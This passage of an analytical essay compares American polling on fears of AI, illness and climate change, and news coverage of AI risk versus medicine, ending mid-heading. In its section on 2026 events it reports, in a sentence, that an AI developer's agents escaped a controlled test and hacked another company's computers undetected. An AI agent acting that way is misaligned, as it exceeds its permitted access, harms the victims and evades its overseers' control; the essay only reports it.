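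Tangermann (2026), in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI*, presented the result as evidence that Americans fear AI more than a loved one getting cancer. The difference is a tenth of a percentage point, or about one person in a sample of this size, and the margin of error is 3.79 points. Popular Science rightly calls the order of the third to tenth fears a toss-up. The illness item also covered any serious illness, not just cancer, and the AI item covered only AI's effect on politics. It is fairer to say that Americans were about equally likely to report each fear.

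Even a tie with a loved one's illness is a striking result for a technology, and the same people rated both fears on the same scale. Unlike the extinction polls, Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) ranks each fear by the share of people who reported being afraid or very afraid of it. People do not have to choose between fears, so someone who is very afraid of ten things counts towards all ten. The ranking shows which fears are the most widespread, but a fear can be widespread without being many people's greatest one.

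None of the highly ranked items concerned extinction. AI hurting the economy came seventh, with 49.7%. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) adds that harm to the environment ranked just below high medical bills (18th), and that AI replacing people at work and AI harming personal relationships were both in the top 25. The respondents answered in the spring, before the warnings of September 2026.

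Earlier editions of the survey included one question about AI, although Popular Science describes 2026 as the first year it asked about the subject. In Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 10* (2024), 46.8% were afraid of AI replacing people in the workforce, and in 2025 the share was 49.2%. AI's arrival in the top ten is therefore partly due to the new questions. Having several AI items instead of one also made it more likely that at least one would rank highly.

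In the earlier editions, whether AI ranked above illness depended on which question about illness it was compared with. In 2025, according to Chapman University, 41.2% of respondents were afraid of becoming seriously ill themselves, 8 points below the share who were afraid of AI replacing workers. But 58.9% were afraid of a loved one becoming seriously ill, almost 10 points above the share for AI.

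By 2026 the share of Americans afraid of a loved one's illness had fallen by about 7 points, and AI would not have drawn level without this fall. The fall seems unlikely to mean that Americans cared less about their families. The share afraid of corrupt officials fell by 8 points over the same year, from 69.1% to 61.1%, so people may have reported less fear in general, or the survey may have reached a slightly different group. Either way, AI's position in the 2026 ranking is more reliable than the apparent decline in the fear of illness.

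### What people name without a list

Gallup asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" without offering any answers. In July 2026, it asked a random sample of 1,200 adults by telephone, with a margin of error of 4 points.

The results have no separate category for AI. The nearest is "advancement of computers/technology", which received less than 0.5% of answers in every month from January to July 2026 except April, when it reached 1%. In a sample of 1,200, less than 0.5% means fewer than six people. Some worries about AI may have gone into other categories, such as unemployment and jobs, but no more than 3% of people gave that answer in any of these months, and most of them were probably not thinking of AI.

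Few people named medical topics either. Between 2% and 5% named health care, but that is much broader than medical research, and many of them were probably thinking of its cost. The share naming cancer, diseases or viruses never reached 0.5% and was zero in March and April, so this question alone would suggest that Americans are almost indifferent to cancer. The environment, pollution and climate change together got 1% or less. In July the leading answers were the government or poor leadership (28%), immigration (12%), the general state of the economy (11%) and the cost of living (11%).

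The question's wording also makes people less likely to name AI. A person who fears that AI will escape human control in 20 years could reasonably answer that the most important problem facing the country today is inflation. The wording has the same effect on climate change, which was the most common answer in Britain to the open-ended question about extinction but is almost absent from the answers to this one.

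Health care appears to be a much bigger worry when people rate problems from a list. *Americans See Health Care Costs, Inflation as Big Problems Facing the Nation* (Shepard, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,103 American adults between 20 and 26 April 2026 how big a problem each item on a list was for the country. Economic issues dominated the ranking, and the share who considered the affordability of health care a very big problem had risen over the past year. In the same month, only 3% of Gallup's respondents named health care when they were given no list. The gap between rating a problem as serious and naming it first therefore also occurs with topics other than AI, including ones people know well.

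The timing of the July survey does not explain AI's low score either. The Quinnipiac University Poll found in September that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same share as in March. Yet in March, fewer than 0.5% of people named technology as the country's main problem.

The next table compares AI with illness in the surveys that put both to the same people.

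| Survey | What people had to do | AI | Illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023 | Choose the likeliest cause of extinction | 4% | 8% (pandemic) |
| YouGov, Britain, 2023 | Choose up to three causes of extinction from a list | 17% | 29% (pandemic) |
| Elsey and Moss, Britain, summer 2024 | Name three causes of extinction | 9% | 37% (pandemic) |
| Popular Science on Chapman's survey, US, spring 2026 | Rate each fear separately | 51.9% (harm to politics) | 51.8% (a loved one's serious illness) |
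| Gallup, US, July 2026 | Name the country's most important problem | under 0.5% (all technology) | under 0.5% (cancer, diseases and viruses) |

AI ranks clearly below illness in the three questions about extinction and level with it in the other two. All five comparisons treat illness as a danger, so they don't measure interest in medical research.

### How most people can be concerned while few name AI first

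A small example shows how both results can be true of the same people. Suppose 100 people rate three worries from 0 to 10, and anyone who rates AI at 5 or more would tell a pollster they are concerned about it. The ratings are invented, but 73 of the 100 people count as concerned, to match the 73% in the Quinnipiac University Poll.

| Number of people | Cost of living | Health care | AI | Worry they would name first |
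|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 9 | 7 | 6 | Cost of living |
| 26 | 6 | 9 | 7 | Health care |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 9 | AI |
| 27 | 8 | 6 | 2 | Cost of living |

Of the 100 people, 73 (45 + 26 + 2) are concerned about AI, but only two would name it first. An open-ended question about the biggest problem records only the problem each person rates highest. All 100 people are concerned about health care, but only 26 would name it.

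Concern can also rise sharply without changing the ranking. Suppose that three years earlier the 45 people in the top row had rated AI at 4 instead of 6, and all other ratings were the same. Concern about AI would have risen from 28% to 73%, but only two people would have named it first on either date.

The number of people who name AI as their top worry can also rise sharply while the number concerned about it stays the same. If the 26 people who rate AI at 7 raised their rating to 10, they would put it ahead of health care, and the number naming AI first would rise from 2 to 28, but the number concerned would still be 73. When many people rate a topic just below their main worry, its share can rise quickly after a dramatic event, so a low share in an open-ended poll is a poor predictor of what people will say a few months later.

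In practice, people may not have a fixed rating for each worry and may name whatever was on the news that morning. That would make the share who name a given worry in an open-ended question even more sensitive to events.

### Whether the 2026 polls overturn the older rankings

The 2026 polls are good evidence that concern has risen. The most closely matched old and new questions come from YouGov in 2023 and the Quinnipiac University Poll in September 2026. YouGov found that 18% of Americans were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Quinnipiac found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival. The combined share rose by 27 points, and the share who were very concerned more than doubled.

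Some of the increase may come from the wording, since it is easier to be concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten survival than that it might end the human race. The two organisations may also have reached different kinds of people. But a difference of 27 points is too large to attribute to these causes with any confidence.

It is less clear how much more likely people now think a catastrophe is. About two-thirds saw at least a moderate chance of one in Politico's poll, while 22% told Rethink Priorities in 2023 that extinction within 50 years was at least moderately likely. This doesn't show that the share has tripled, because Landymore's account of the Politico question mentions no time limit, and omitting one can change the results considerably. When YouGov asked about extinction from AI without a time limit in 2023, 44% thought it very or somewhat likely, twice the Rethink Priorities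 figure.

None of this overturns the older rankings, because Quinnipiac, Politico, CBS News and AP-NORC did not ask people to compare AI with pandemics, nuclear war or climate change. Concern about those threats may have risen too. In the Popular Science account of the 2026 fears survey, another world war still ranked above every AI item. The share of people afraid of AI harming politics cannot be compared with the share who once thought AI was the most likely cause of extinction.

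The earlier rankings are too old to describe opinion in late 2026. AI got 4% in the United States and 17% in Britain in 2023, before much of the recent rise in concern. The best sign of a change in rank is the rise since 2024 in the share of people naming AI in Otto's open-ended extinction surveys. Even the latest figure, 24%, is well below the 37% who named pandemics in Elsey and Moss's British survey, although this comparison is indirect and Otto's sample was small.

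## How much news AI risk and medical research receive

Between January 2025 and June 2026, about 10% of stories in English-language news media mentioned AI and about 2% mentioned climate change. Simon (2026), in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, searched at least 1,600 outlets for both topics on Media Cloud, an open platform for analysing news. He did not count stories about medicine, so it is less certain how AI coverage compares with medical coverage.

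AI appears in one news story in ten, yet in Gallup's July 2026 poll, fewer than one American in 200 named advances in technology as the country's most important problem. At least part of the reason is that most of the AI stories have little to do with serious danger.

### Agenda-setting and news values

Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people think are important. The communication researchers Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw introduced the idea in 1972. They had asked undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, about the main issues of the 1968 presidential election, and measured how much news coverage each issue received. The issues ranked in almost the same order on both measures. This doesn't show whether the coverage or the voters' concern came first, because editors also choose subjects they believe their readers already care about.

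News coverage probably matters more for AI risk than for illness, because people learn about illness from their own bodies, their relatives and their doctors. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) point out that news can shape opinion most on new technologies, which ordinary people have seldom experienced. Many people now use chatbots, but hardly anyone has seen an AI system escape human control, so people learn about that danger from the news or from fiction.

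When news coverage of climate change fell, people soon noticed. According to Grist's *The planet is overheating. Why is the news looking away?* (2026), global coverage has fallen 38% since its peak in 2021. The share of Americans who said they heard about global warming in the news at least once a week fell from 35% in 2022 to 17% in December 2025. The question was only about what people had heard, so they may still think the issue is as important as before.

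Newsrooms receive far more material than they can publish. Journalism researchers call the qualities that help a story get published "news values". These include novelty, conflict, relevance to the audience and the involvement of a well-known person. A new cancer drug is highly relevant because most readers know someone who has had cancer. Warnings about AI have depended more on well-known people to get coverage.

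Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched British newspapers for articles that mentioned AI and used the phrase "existential risk". She found about 200 published between 2007 and June 2023. That is about one a month across all the newspapers, although the search missed stories that used words such as "extinction" instead. The physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Martin Rees appeared repeatedly, and open letters gave reporters events to cover.

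AI safety research has few of these advantages. A team might find a way to make a chatbot slightly less likely to mislead its testers. The result would be new, but a story about it would have no patient, conflict or celebrity, and a reporter would need several paragraphs to explain why it was useful.

### How a medical finding reaches the news

A medical news story often starts with a paper that a journal has accepted after peer review, in which other specialists check the work. The journal or the researchers' university then writes a press release with a plain summary and a quotation from one of the researchers.

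Reporters usually receive a paper's press release a few days early, under embargo. They may read the paper and interview people, but must not publish before a set hour. A health reporter picks one or two of the week's releases, reads the paper if there is time, and asks an outside expert for a comment. When the embargo ends, many outlets publish at once.

The embargo gives reporters time to check a claim, and the journals' regular schedule gives them a steady supply of stories. But the system also gives press officers a lot of influence over what the public reads. Petroc Sumner and colleagues showed this in a 2014 study in the medical journal *BMJ*. They compared 462 health-related press releases from 20 leading British universities with the original papers and with 668 news stories. About 40% of the releases contained more direct advice than the paper, and 33% made a stronger claim about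 cause and effect.

When a press release exaggerated its advice, 58% of the news stories did too, compared with 17% when it did not. For claims about cause and effect, the figures were 81% and 18%. Press releases may not cause all of this difference, because a press officer and a reporter could independently exaggerate the same tempting result. Even so, much of the exaggeration in medical news seems to start before a journalist sees the story.

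### How an AI risk story reaches the news

AI risk stories commonly start with a company post, an incident or a preprint, which is a paper that researchers put online before peer review.

When a company announces results in its own post, it chooses the date, describes its own tests and decides which results to include. It may brief a few reporters in advance, but no journal has checked its claims. The story goes to a technology or business reporter, who often has only hours to find someone independent to comment. A preprint lets outside researchers examine the methods, though they may not finish before the first articles appear. When the story is about an incident, the reporter can describe an event and perhaps a victim, but often has to get the technical details from the company whose system caused the harm.

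Speed also discourages reporters from returning to a story. In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, Marisa Porto, who holds a chair in local news at the University of North Carolina, says coverage lacks follow-up reporting on whether a product worked and whether people adopted it. By the time anyone can tell, newsrooms have often moved on to the next launch. Charlie Warzel, who covers technology for *The Atlantic*, says journalists flock to whatever fills their social media feeds.

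Reporters covering AI have long relied on company sources. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) analysed 399 articles that five American newspapers published between 2009 and September 2018. About 65% cited someone from a company and 29% cited a scientist. Business was the most common main topic, accounting for just over a third of the articles.

A few specialists also write a large share of the coverage. Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, counted 1,098 people who wrote about AI in *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo* between 2010 and May 2021. One of them, Cade Metz, wrote close to 200 articles for *Wired* and *The New York Times*. If these few specialists find a risk unconvincing or dull, readers of these outlets may hear little about it.

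Medical reporters can wait for a peer-reviewed paper, but many AI stories never have one. Still, drug companies announce trial results to investors before journals review them, and some AI safety research appears in journals.

### AI, climate and health in the news

Simon's comparison is the fairest of the recent counts because it covers the same outlets and months for both topics. However, it measures mentions, so an article about school homework that refers to AI once counts as much as a long investigation of AI, and an article on a heatwave that never uses the words "climate change" may not count at all.

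Only about 0.05% of stories mentioned both AI and climate change. If 10% of stories mention AI, 2% mention climate change, and the two are unrelated, about 0.2% should mention both (0.10 × 0.02), which is four times the actual figure. Reporters appear to treat the two as separate subjects, even though the energy use of data centres is an obvious link between them.

American figures confirm that climate coverage is low. In a Media Cloud collection of 248 US outlets, the phrase "climate change" appeared in 2.4% of stories in 2021, 1.3% in 2025 and 1.1% in the first three months of 2026, according to Truthdig's *Climate Coverage Plunges, Though Crisis More Dire Than Ever* (2026). Worldwide, climate coverage fell by 14% between 2024 and 2025, according to CU Boulder's *Climate change media coverage fell 14% in 2025* (2026). AI's 10% share of American news is about four times climate change's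 2021 share, so the decline in climate news accounts for only a small part of AI's lead.

Newspapers have traditionally given medicine more space than other sciences, and Emma Weitkamp found this in the British press in a 2003 study. In a 2007 count, Pew found that health and medicine made up roughly 4% of American news. That figure is hard to compare with the 10% for AI because the two are almost 20 years apart and Pew sorted stories by their main subject, while many stories that mention AI are mainly about something else.

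To compare the two topics properly, researchers would also need to search Simon's outlets for medical terms, and the result would depend heavily on which terms they chose. Searching for "health" would bring in articles about hospital budgets and insurance, while "clinical trial" would miss most stories about new treatments. Some articles would also belong to both topics. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) found in *Disappointment or hype?* that 16% of the articles about AI in a sample from American newspapers in 2021 and 2022 mentioned a medical benefit.

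### Which risks appear in AI news

The 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues shows most clearly how news coverage of existential risk compares with coverage of other AI risks. They searched an international news database for English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 using 41 AI terms. After removing company blogs and other unsuitable sites, they downloaded 42,853 articles from 168 outlets. They could not retrieve most of the remaining articles, often because of paywalls, so the sample leans towards free news.

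They then used GPT-4o, an AI model, to find articles that reported a negative impact of AI and summarise each impact. It found 47,731 impacts in 16,312 articles, which made up 38% of the sample. The researchers sorted 1,060 summaries by hand, developed categories from them, and had the model sort the rest.

The first column of figures in the table gives their results. The second converts these into shares of all 42,853 AI articles.

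| Type of risk | Share of articles reporting a negative impact | Share of all AI articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal (job losses, deception, effects on politics) | 50.6% | 19.3% |
| Legal and rights-related (privacy, discrimination) | 32.9% | 12.5% |
| Cognitive (over-reliance, mental health) | 14.2% | 5.4% |
| Content safety (abusive or dangerous material) | 8.3% | 3.2% |
| Existential (extinction, loss of control) | 7.2% | 2.8% |
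| Environmental | 1.9% | 0.7% |

An article can report several risks, so the shares overlap. Existential risk ranked fifth of the six, well below privacy and discrimination but above environmental damage.

The ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages. Allaham and colleagues checked the model against their own coding, and it had an F1 score of 0.60. F1 combines how many cases a model finds with how often it is right, and a perfect score is 1. They dropped six other categories because the model handled them poorly. It still misclassified some items in the categories they kept, though often into another plausible category. These errors could move existential risk above or below content safety, which is only a percentage point away, but are unlikely to raise it to the level of legal risks.

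A second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), sorted the negative impacts in 12,385 articles from six countries into the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks. GPT-4o's coding was more accurate than in the first study, scoring 0.90. Of the US articles, 37.3% covered socioeconomic and environmental harm, 31.1% covered malicious use, and 20.0% covered "AI system safety, failures and limitations". The last domain includes both extinction and ordinary malfunctions, so these figures are less informative about extinction than the first study's.

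The meaning of "AI safety" in the news depends on the outlet. In coverage of system safety, left-leaning American outlets tended to write about unreliable chatbots with weak guardrails, while right-leaning ones tended to write about mass harm or loss of control over civilisation. In the 27-country study, existential risk also appeared more often in right-leaning outlets, in 9.1% of their articles on AI's negative impacts compared with 6.8% in left-leaning outlets.

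Right-leaning outlets gave AI risk more coverage, but in September 2026 Republicans were much less likely than Democrats to call AI's risks very serious. The news samples end two years earlier, and an outlet's politics are only a rough guide to its readers', but the mismatch is a reason not to infer concern directly from the amount of coverage.

Studies of older articles found even less about existential risk. Vicsek and colleagues had students code 208 articles published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022. The most common criticism, in 53% of the articles, was that AI did not work well enough. Mass job losses came up in five articles, and a threat to humanity in only a few. The study appeared in 2026, but its articles predate ChatGPT's release, so it can't be used to describe current news.

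Nguyen and Hekman used software to group 3,098 articles by vocabulary. The software produced 14 groups, including healthcare, weapons, and robots in culture, but none about extinction. This is better evidence of how much coverage extinction received than their separate count of risks, because the count included only bias, surveillance, cybercrime and disinformation. In an earlier sample, Chuan and colleagues found some mentions of threats to human existence, but these were vaguer than the discussions of job losses, privacy or misuse.

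### Existential risk as a share of all news

Two very different claims can sound alike: that AI gets a lot of news, and that the danger of AI gets a lot of news. Simon's figure supports the first. To estimate the second, it has to be multiplied by the share of AI stories that concern danger:

- Stories that mention AI: 10% of all news.
- Stories that report a negative impact of AI: 10% × 38% = 3.8% of all news.
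- Stories that raise an existential risk from AI: 10% × 2.8% = 0.28% of all news, or about one in 360.

On this estimate, climate change gets about seven times as much coverage as existential risk from AI, even though AI as a whole gets five times as much as climate change. The calculation is rough because it combines two sets of outlets and two periods. It also assumes that stories in Simon's broad count are as likely to discuss danger as those in the 27-country sample. If many of the stories he counted mention AI only in passing, the true shares are lower.

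News about existential risk has probably grown since 2024, and both counts end before the surge that followed the AI incidents of summer 2026. As an illustration, if existential risk's share of AI news had tripled, it would account for about 0.8% of all news, still less than half of climate change's 2%.

A broad search for risk-related words gives a much higher figure. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) found that the share of *Wall Street Journal* articles containing at least one AI term and one risk term rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025. These figures are closer to upper limits than estimates, because an article can contain both kinds of term without discussing a danger from AI, and a business newspaper probably writes about AI more than most newspapers do.

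Shen also looked for recurring themes in these articles and matched them to the MIT domains. This produced usable measures for privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm, but none for system safety, the domain that includes loss of control.

Neither calculation measures coverage of AI safety research separately. An article about extinction may quote a worried scientist without describing any safety research, just as an article about a cancer patient may not mention a clinical trial. The share of news about AI safety research could be smaller than 0.28%, or larger if reporters often cover work on bias and reliability.

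### Alarmist and promotional coverage

Critics say that news coverage of AI is too alarmist or too uncritical of the industry, and Nielsen discusses both criticisms in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt describes an "AI panic", in which journalists dwell on possible extinction and so draw attention away from present problems such as discrimination and energy use. Nielsen accepts that some coverage is like this, but concludes that most of it follows the industry's lead and is generally positive.

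Nielsen's evidence includes a 2018 study of the British press, led by J. Scott Brennen, which found that nearly 60% of AI articles were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. A later review of 30 studies, by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, found that coverage of AI was mostly positive and focused on economics. Most of this research predates the boom in generative AI, but Nielsen notes that early work on British headlines from the boom found more warnings of imminent danger.

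The 27-country figures are evidence against the claim that extinction dominates the news. Between 2022 and 2024, articles on privacy, discrimination and other legal risks outnumbered those on existential risk by more than four to one. But Weiss-Blatt's complaint is partly about prominence, and in these figures a front-page warning counts the same as a remark in the last paragraph. Environmental harm, one of the subjects she considers neglected, did get much less coverage than extinction.

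Coverage that follows the industry is usually more favourable. In Vicsek and colleagues' sample, 71% of articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product emphasised its benefits, compared with 12% of those that quoted no such people. The choice of story could explain some of this gap, since a report on a product launch will naturally quote the maker. Even so, 21% of the articles that relied on interested parties were mainly critical.

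The alarm can also come from the industry. The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, so journalists who reported it were repeating a warning from industry leaders. Such coverage fits both Weiss-Blatt's description and Nielsen's.

Karl Bode, a technology writer, made a harsher version of this charge after a wave of warnings in September 2026. In the opinion piece *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026), he accuses the industry of persuading the press to publish "hyperbolic doomsday gibberish". His argument about influence doesn't settle whether the warnings are right, because a company can gain from publicity about a real danger.

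In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used language models to identify the moral of 12,924 English-language articles published since 2022. They report that North American news was more cautionary than news from China, India and the Middle East. This is consistent with the 27-country study, because an article can urge caution about jobs or privacy without mentioning extinction.

The dispute may also persist because people notice the number of alarming stories more readily than their share. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that tracks news reports of harm from AI, says AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. For example, if incident stories doubled from 100 to 200 a month while all AI stories rose from 1,000 to 4,000 (invented figures), someone who follows incidents would see twice as many alarming stories, but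 a researcher who counts all AI stories would find that the alarming share had halved from 10% to 5%.

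## How attention to AI risk has risen and fallen over time

Americans' unease about AI rose sharply between 2022 and 2023 and has stayed near that level since. But fear that AI will end the human race fell by ten percentage points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, then rose by seven points by June 2025.

Most AI polls can't show changes like these because pollsters ask each question only once. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* describes long-run, comparable opinion data on AI as rare. GovAI's review *What does the public think about AI* found mixed evidence on how feelings about AI were changing. Pew Research Center, the Existential Risk Observatory and YouGov have each asked Americans the same question several times, but their three series measure different things.

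### Pew's trend in concern

Pew asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the share who felt more concerned than excited.

| Year | All adults | Ages 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
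| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Fourteen points of the 15-point rise in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT spread widely in that period, and well-known researchers and executives began to warn of extinction, but the survey results don't show how much each contributed. The share who felt more excited than concerned fell from 18% in 2021 to 10% in 2023 and 9% in 2026.

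Overall concern has been flat since 2023, but opinion has kept shifting within age groups. Concern rose by 13 points among people under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64.

The latest survey ran from 22 to 28 June 2026 among 3,488 adults, with a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026), so it was too early to show any effect of the September warnings. It also measures how people feel on balance about AI in daily life, rather than how much attention they pay to its dangers. A teacher who dislikes essays written by chatbots counts as concerned even if she has never thought about losing control of AI.

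In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Gallup asked about job losses over ten years and found a similar increase, from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026.

### The Existential Risk Observatory's awareness series

Open-ended surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of extinction risks, ask people to list three possible causes of human extinction. The share who listed AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. Otto dates only the first three surveys, so the last increase can't be tied to a particular event.

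Each survey had about 300 respondents, so some of these changes are uncertain. The 95% margin of error for the difference between two shares, p₁ and p₂, is 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/300 + p₂(1 − p₂)/300).

- From 7% to 12%, the rise is 5 points and the margin is 4.7.
- From 12% to 15%, the rise is 3 points and the margin is 5.5.
- From 15% to 24%, the rise is 9 points and the margin is 6.3.

Chance could easily explain the middle step, but not the 17-point rise over the whole series. But the formula assumes random samples, and the Observatory recruited volunteers from Prolific. If Prolific's users follow technology more closely than other Americans, or if the kind of person who signs up has changed since 2022, the series could have risen faster than public awareness did.

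Otto considers the upward trend robust, though the method is rough. When the Existential Risk Observatory published the results on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that a place in the top three shows little about how likely a person thinks extinction is. The Observatory accepted the point but doubted that it made much difference. It had also asked people for probabilities, and found that many gave a number, sometimes a high one, even though they saw no existential risk from AI. The two methods usually produced similar trends, which is some evidence that the upward direction is real.

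### Concern about extinction fell before it rose

On 3 April 2023, less than two weeks after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI might end the human race. YouGov has repeated the question several times.

| Date of poll | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% |
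| 20 November 2023 | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 43% |

The November 2023 figure comes from a smaller poll, YouGov (2023), and the low point comes from MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI*. The later polls had about 1,100 respondents and a margin of error of roughly 4 points, so the ten-point fall to 36% is too large to be due to chance. The recovery to 43% is less certain, since the margin of error for the difference between two such polls is about 5.7 points.

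Other answers make it more likely that the recovery was real. YouGov reports that the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025, 41% in April and 47% in June. Between March and June, the shares who were very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology, loss of creativity and loss of face-to-face contact each rose by five points. These equal rises could mean that the June sample happened to include more anxious people, but that would not explain the increase over the earlier polls.

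Different worries about AI followed different trends. The share of workers who feared losing their own job or hours was 35% in both July 2023 and June 2025. The share who expected fewer jobs in their industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, while fear of extinction was rising again.

The Observatory's awareness figure did not fall when YouGov's series did. More people may have become able to name AI as a possible cause of extinction while fewer felt alarmed by it, just as someone can know about asteroid impacts without worrying about them. This is only a guess, because the two organisations used very different samples and questions.

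In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported growing concern on the political left. Quinnipiac's poll that month used different wording, so its results can't be added to the YouGov series.

### The events of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's computers without either company knowing at first. In September, a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that within ten years at more than 10%. Leaders of the main AI companies called for slower development and stronger oversight. Later that month, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was withholding a new model over safety concerns.

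Shortly before these events, many voters already believed in the danger but didn't treat it as a political priority. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled between 29 May and 3 June 2026 thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% placed AI among their two most important issues. Attention could therefore rise once events made a risk people already knew about seem more urgent.

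The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken at the height of the September warnings. The four-day online poll of 1,277 adults ended on 20 September. Sixty-nine percent said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. That is high for a technology story, but it probably overstates the audience. People exaggerate how much news they follow, as Prior showed for television news, and the question described the story before asking about it. Reuters/Ipsos had not asked the question before, because the story was new.

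The poll did repeat one question, first asked in March, about whether AI was having a negative impact on society. Thirty-nine percent thought it was, up from 36% in August, and no earlier result had been higher. The poll's margin of error is 3 points, which makes the margin on the difference between two polls of this size about 4.2 points, so the rise could be chance. The question is also about AI's present effects, so someone alarmed by a warning about the next ten years could reasonably give the same answer in September as in August.

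News of the slowdown therefore seems to have reached a large audience, but answers hardly changed on the only question that Reuters/Ipsos asked both before and after it.

### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs offered an explanation of why public attention rises and falls in his 1972 essay *Up and Down with Ecology*. He argued that attention to many social problems follows a cycle that depends only partly on how serious the problem is. The cycle has five stages:

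1. The problem exists and may already alarm specialists, but the public takes little notice.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that society can solve the problem if it tries hard enough.
3. People begin to see what a solution would cost, including sacrifices by groups that benefit from the cause of the problem.
4. Interest declines. Some people become discouraged, some avoid a frightening subject and others get bored, while a newer issue draws the public's attention.
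5. The issue enters a long period of low attention with occasional revivals. Interest stays higher than it was at the start, partly because the agencies and programmes created during the alarm continue to work.

Downs expected this pattern when most people do not suffer from a problem, its causes benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it is not exciting enough to hold an audience. He thought attention to the environment would fade more slowly than attention to other issues because pollution is visible and threatens almost everyone.

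AI risk meets the condition about benefits, because many people use the technology and investment in data centres is supporting the American economy. It only partly meets the condition about suffering, since few people have suffered a serious AI accident but many expect to lose work. The hardest condition to judge is whether the subject can stay exciting. Agents breaking out of a test make a dramatic story, but people might lose interest after several similar incidents.

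The public in autumn 2026 also lacked the optimism that Downs expected after an alarming discovery. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. The Los Angeles Times reports that 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and that few Americans thought either party would handle it better. People had started arguing over the trade-offs almost at once. Trump opposed a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage, and data centres had become an issue in the midterm elections.

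### Testing the cycle on climate change and Covid-19

Climate change is a good test of Downs's theory because the problem has continued while attention has fallen, as the theory predicts. News coverage has shrunk since its 2021 peak, and fewer Americans now hear about global warming in the news each week.

Belief in the danger of climate change seems to have lasted better than news coverage of it. Climate change was still the most common answer in Elsey and Moss's British survey on extinction, three years after coverage peaked. The surveys cover different countries, so the comparison is indirect, but the result fits Downs's expectation that interest settles above its original level.

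Attention to Covid-19 fell more steeply. In spring 2020 the virus was among the most common answers to Gallup's question about the country's most important problem. By 2026, almost no one named any disease. Covid-19 is a weaker test of Downs's theory, though, because the danger shrank as people gained immunity, so attention would have fallen even if the public had tracked the risk perfectly.

The cycle theory is also hard to disprove. Downs allowed the stages to vary in length, so a defender can treat any revival as one of the occasional recurrences and any long period of interest as an unusually slow decline. In YouGov's extinction series, for example, the fall from 46% to 36% looks like fading interest after the alarm of 2023, but concern was rising again by mid-2025, a year before the agents escaped. An analyst could describe 2026 as a revival within the old cycle or the start of a new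 one.

Search and page-view counts allow a more detailed test of the cycle, because they record behaviour daily and don't depend on people's memories. But they can be misread. Google Trends, for example, sets the highest point in each chart to 100 and scales the other values to match. In a hypothetical case, searches about AI risk might stand at 2 before an incident, reach 100 during it and settle at 10. Interest would appear to have collapsed, even though people were searching five times as often as before the incident. To judge whether interest has changed lastingly, the level before the incident is a more useful comparison than the peak.

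### A temporary peak or a lasting rise

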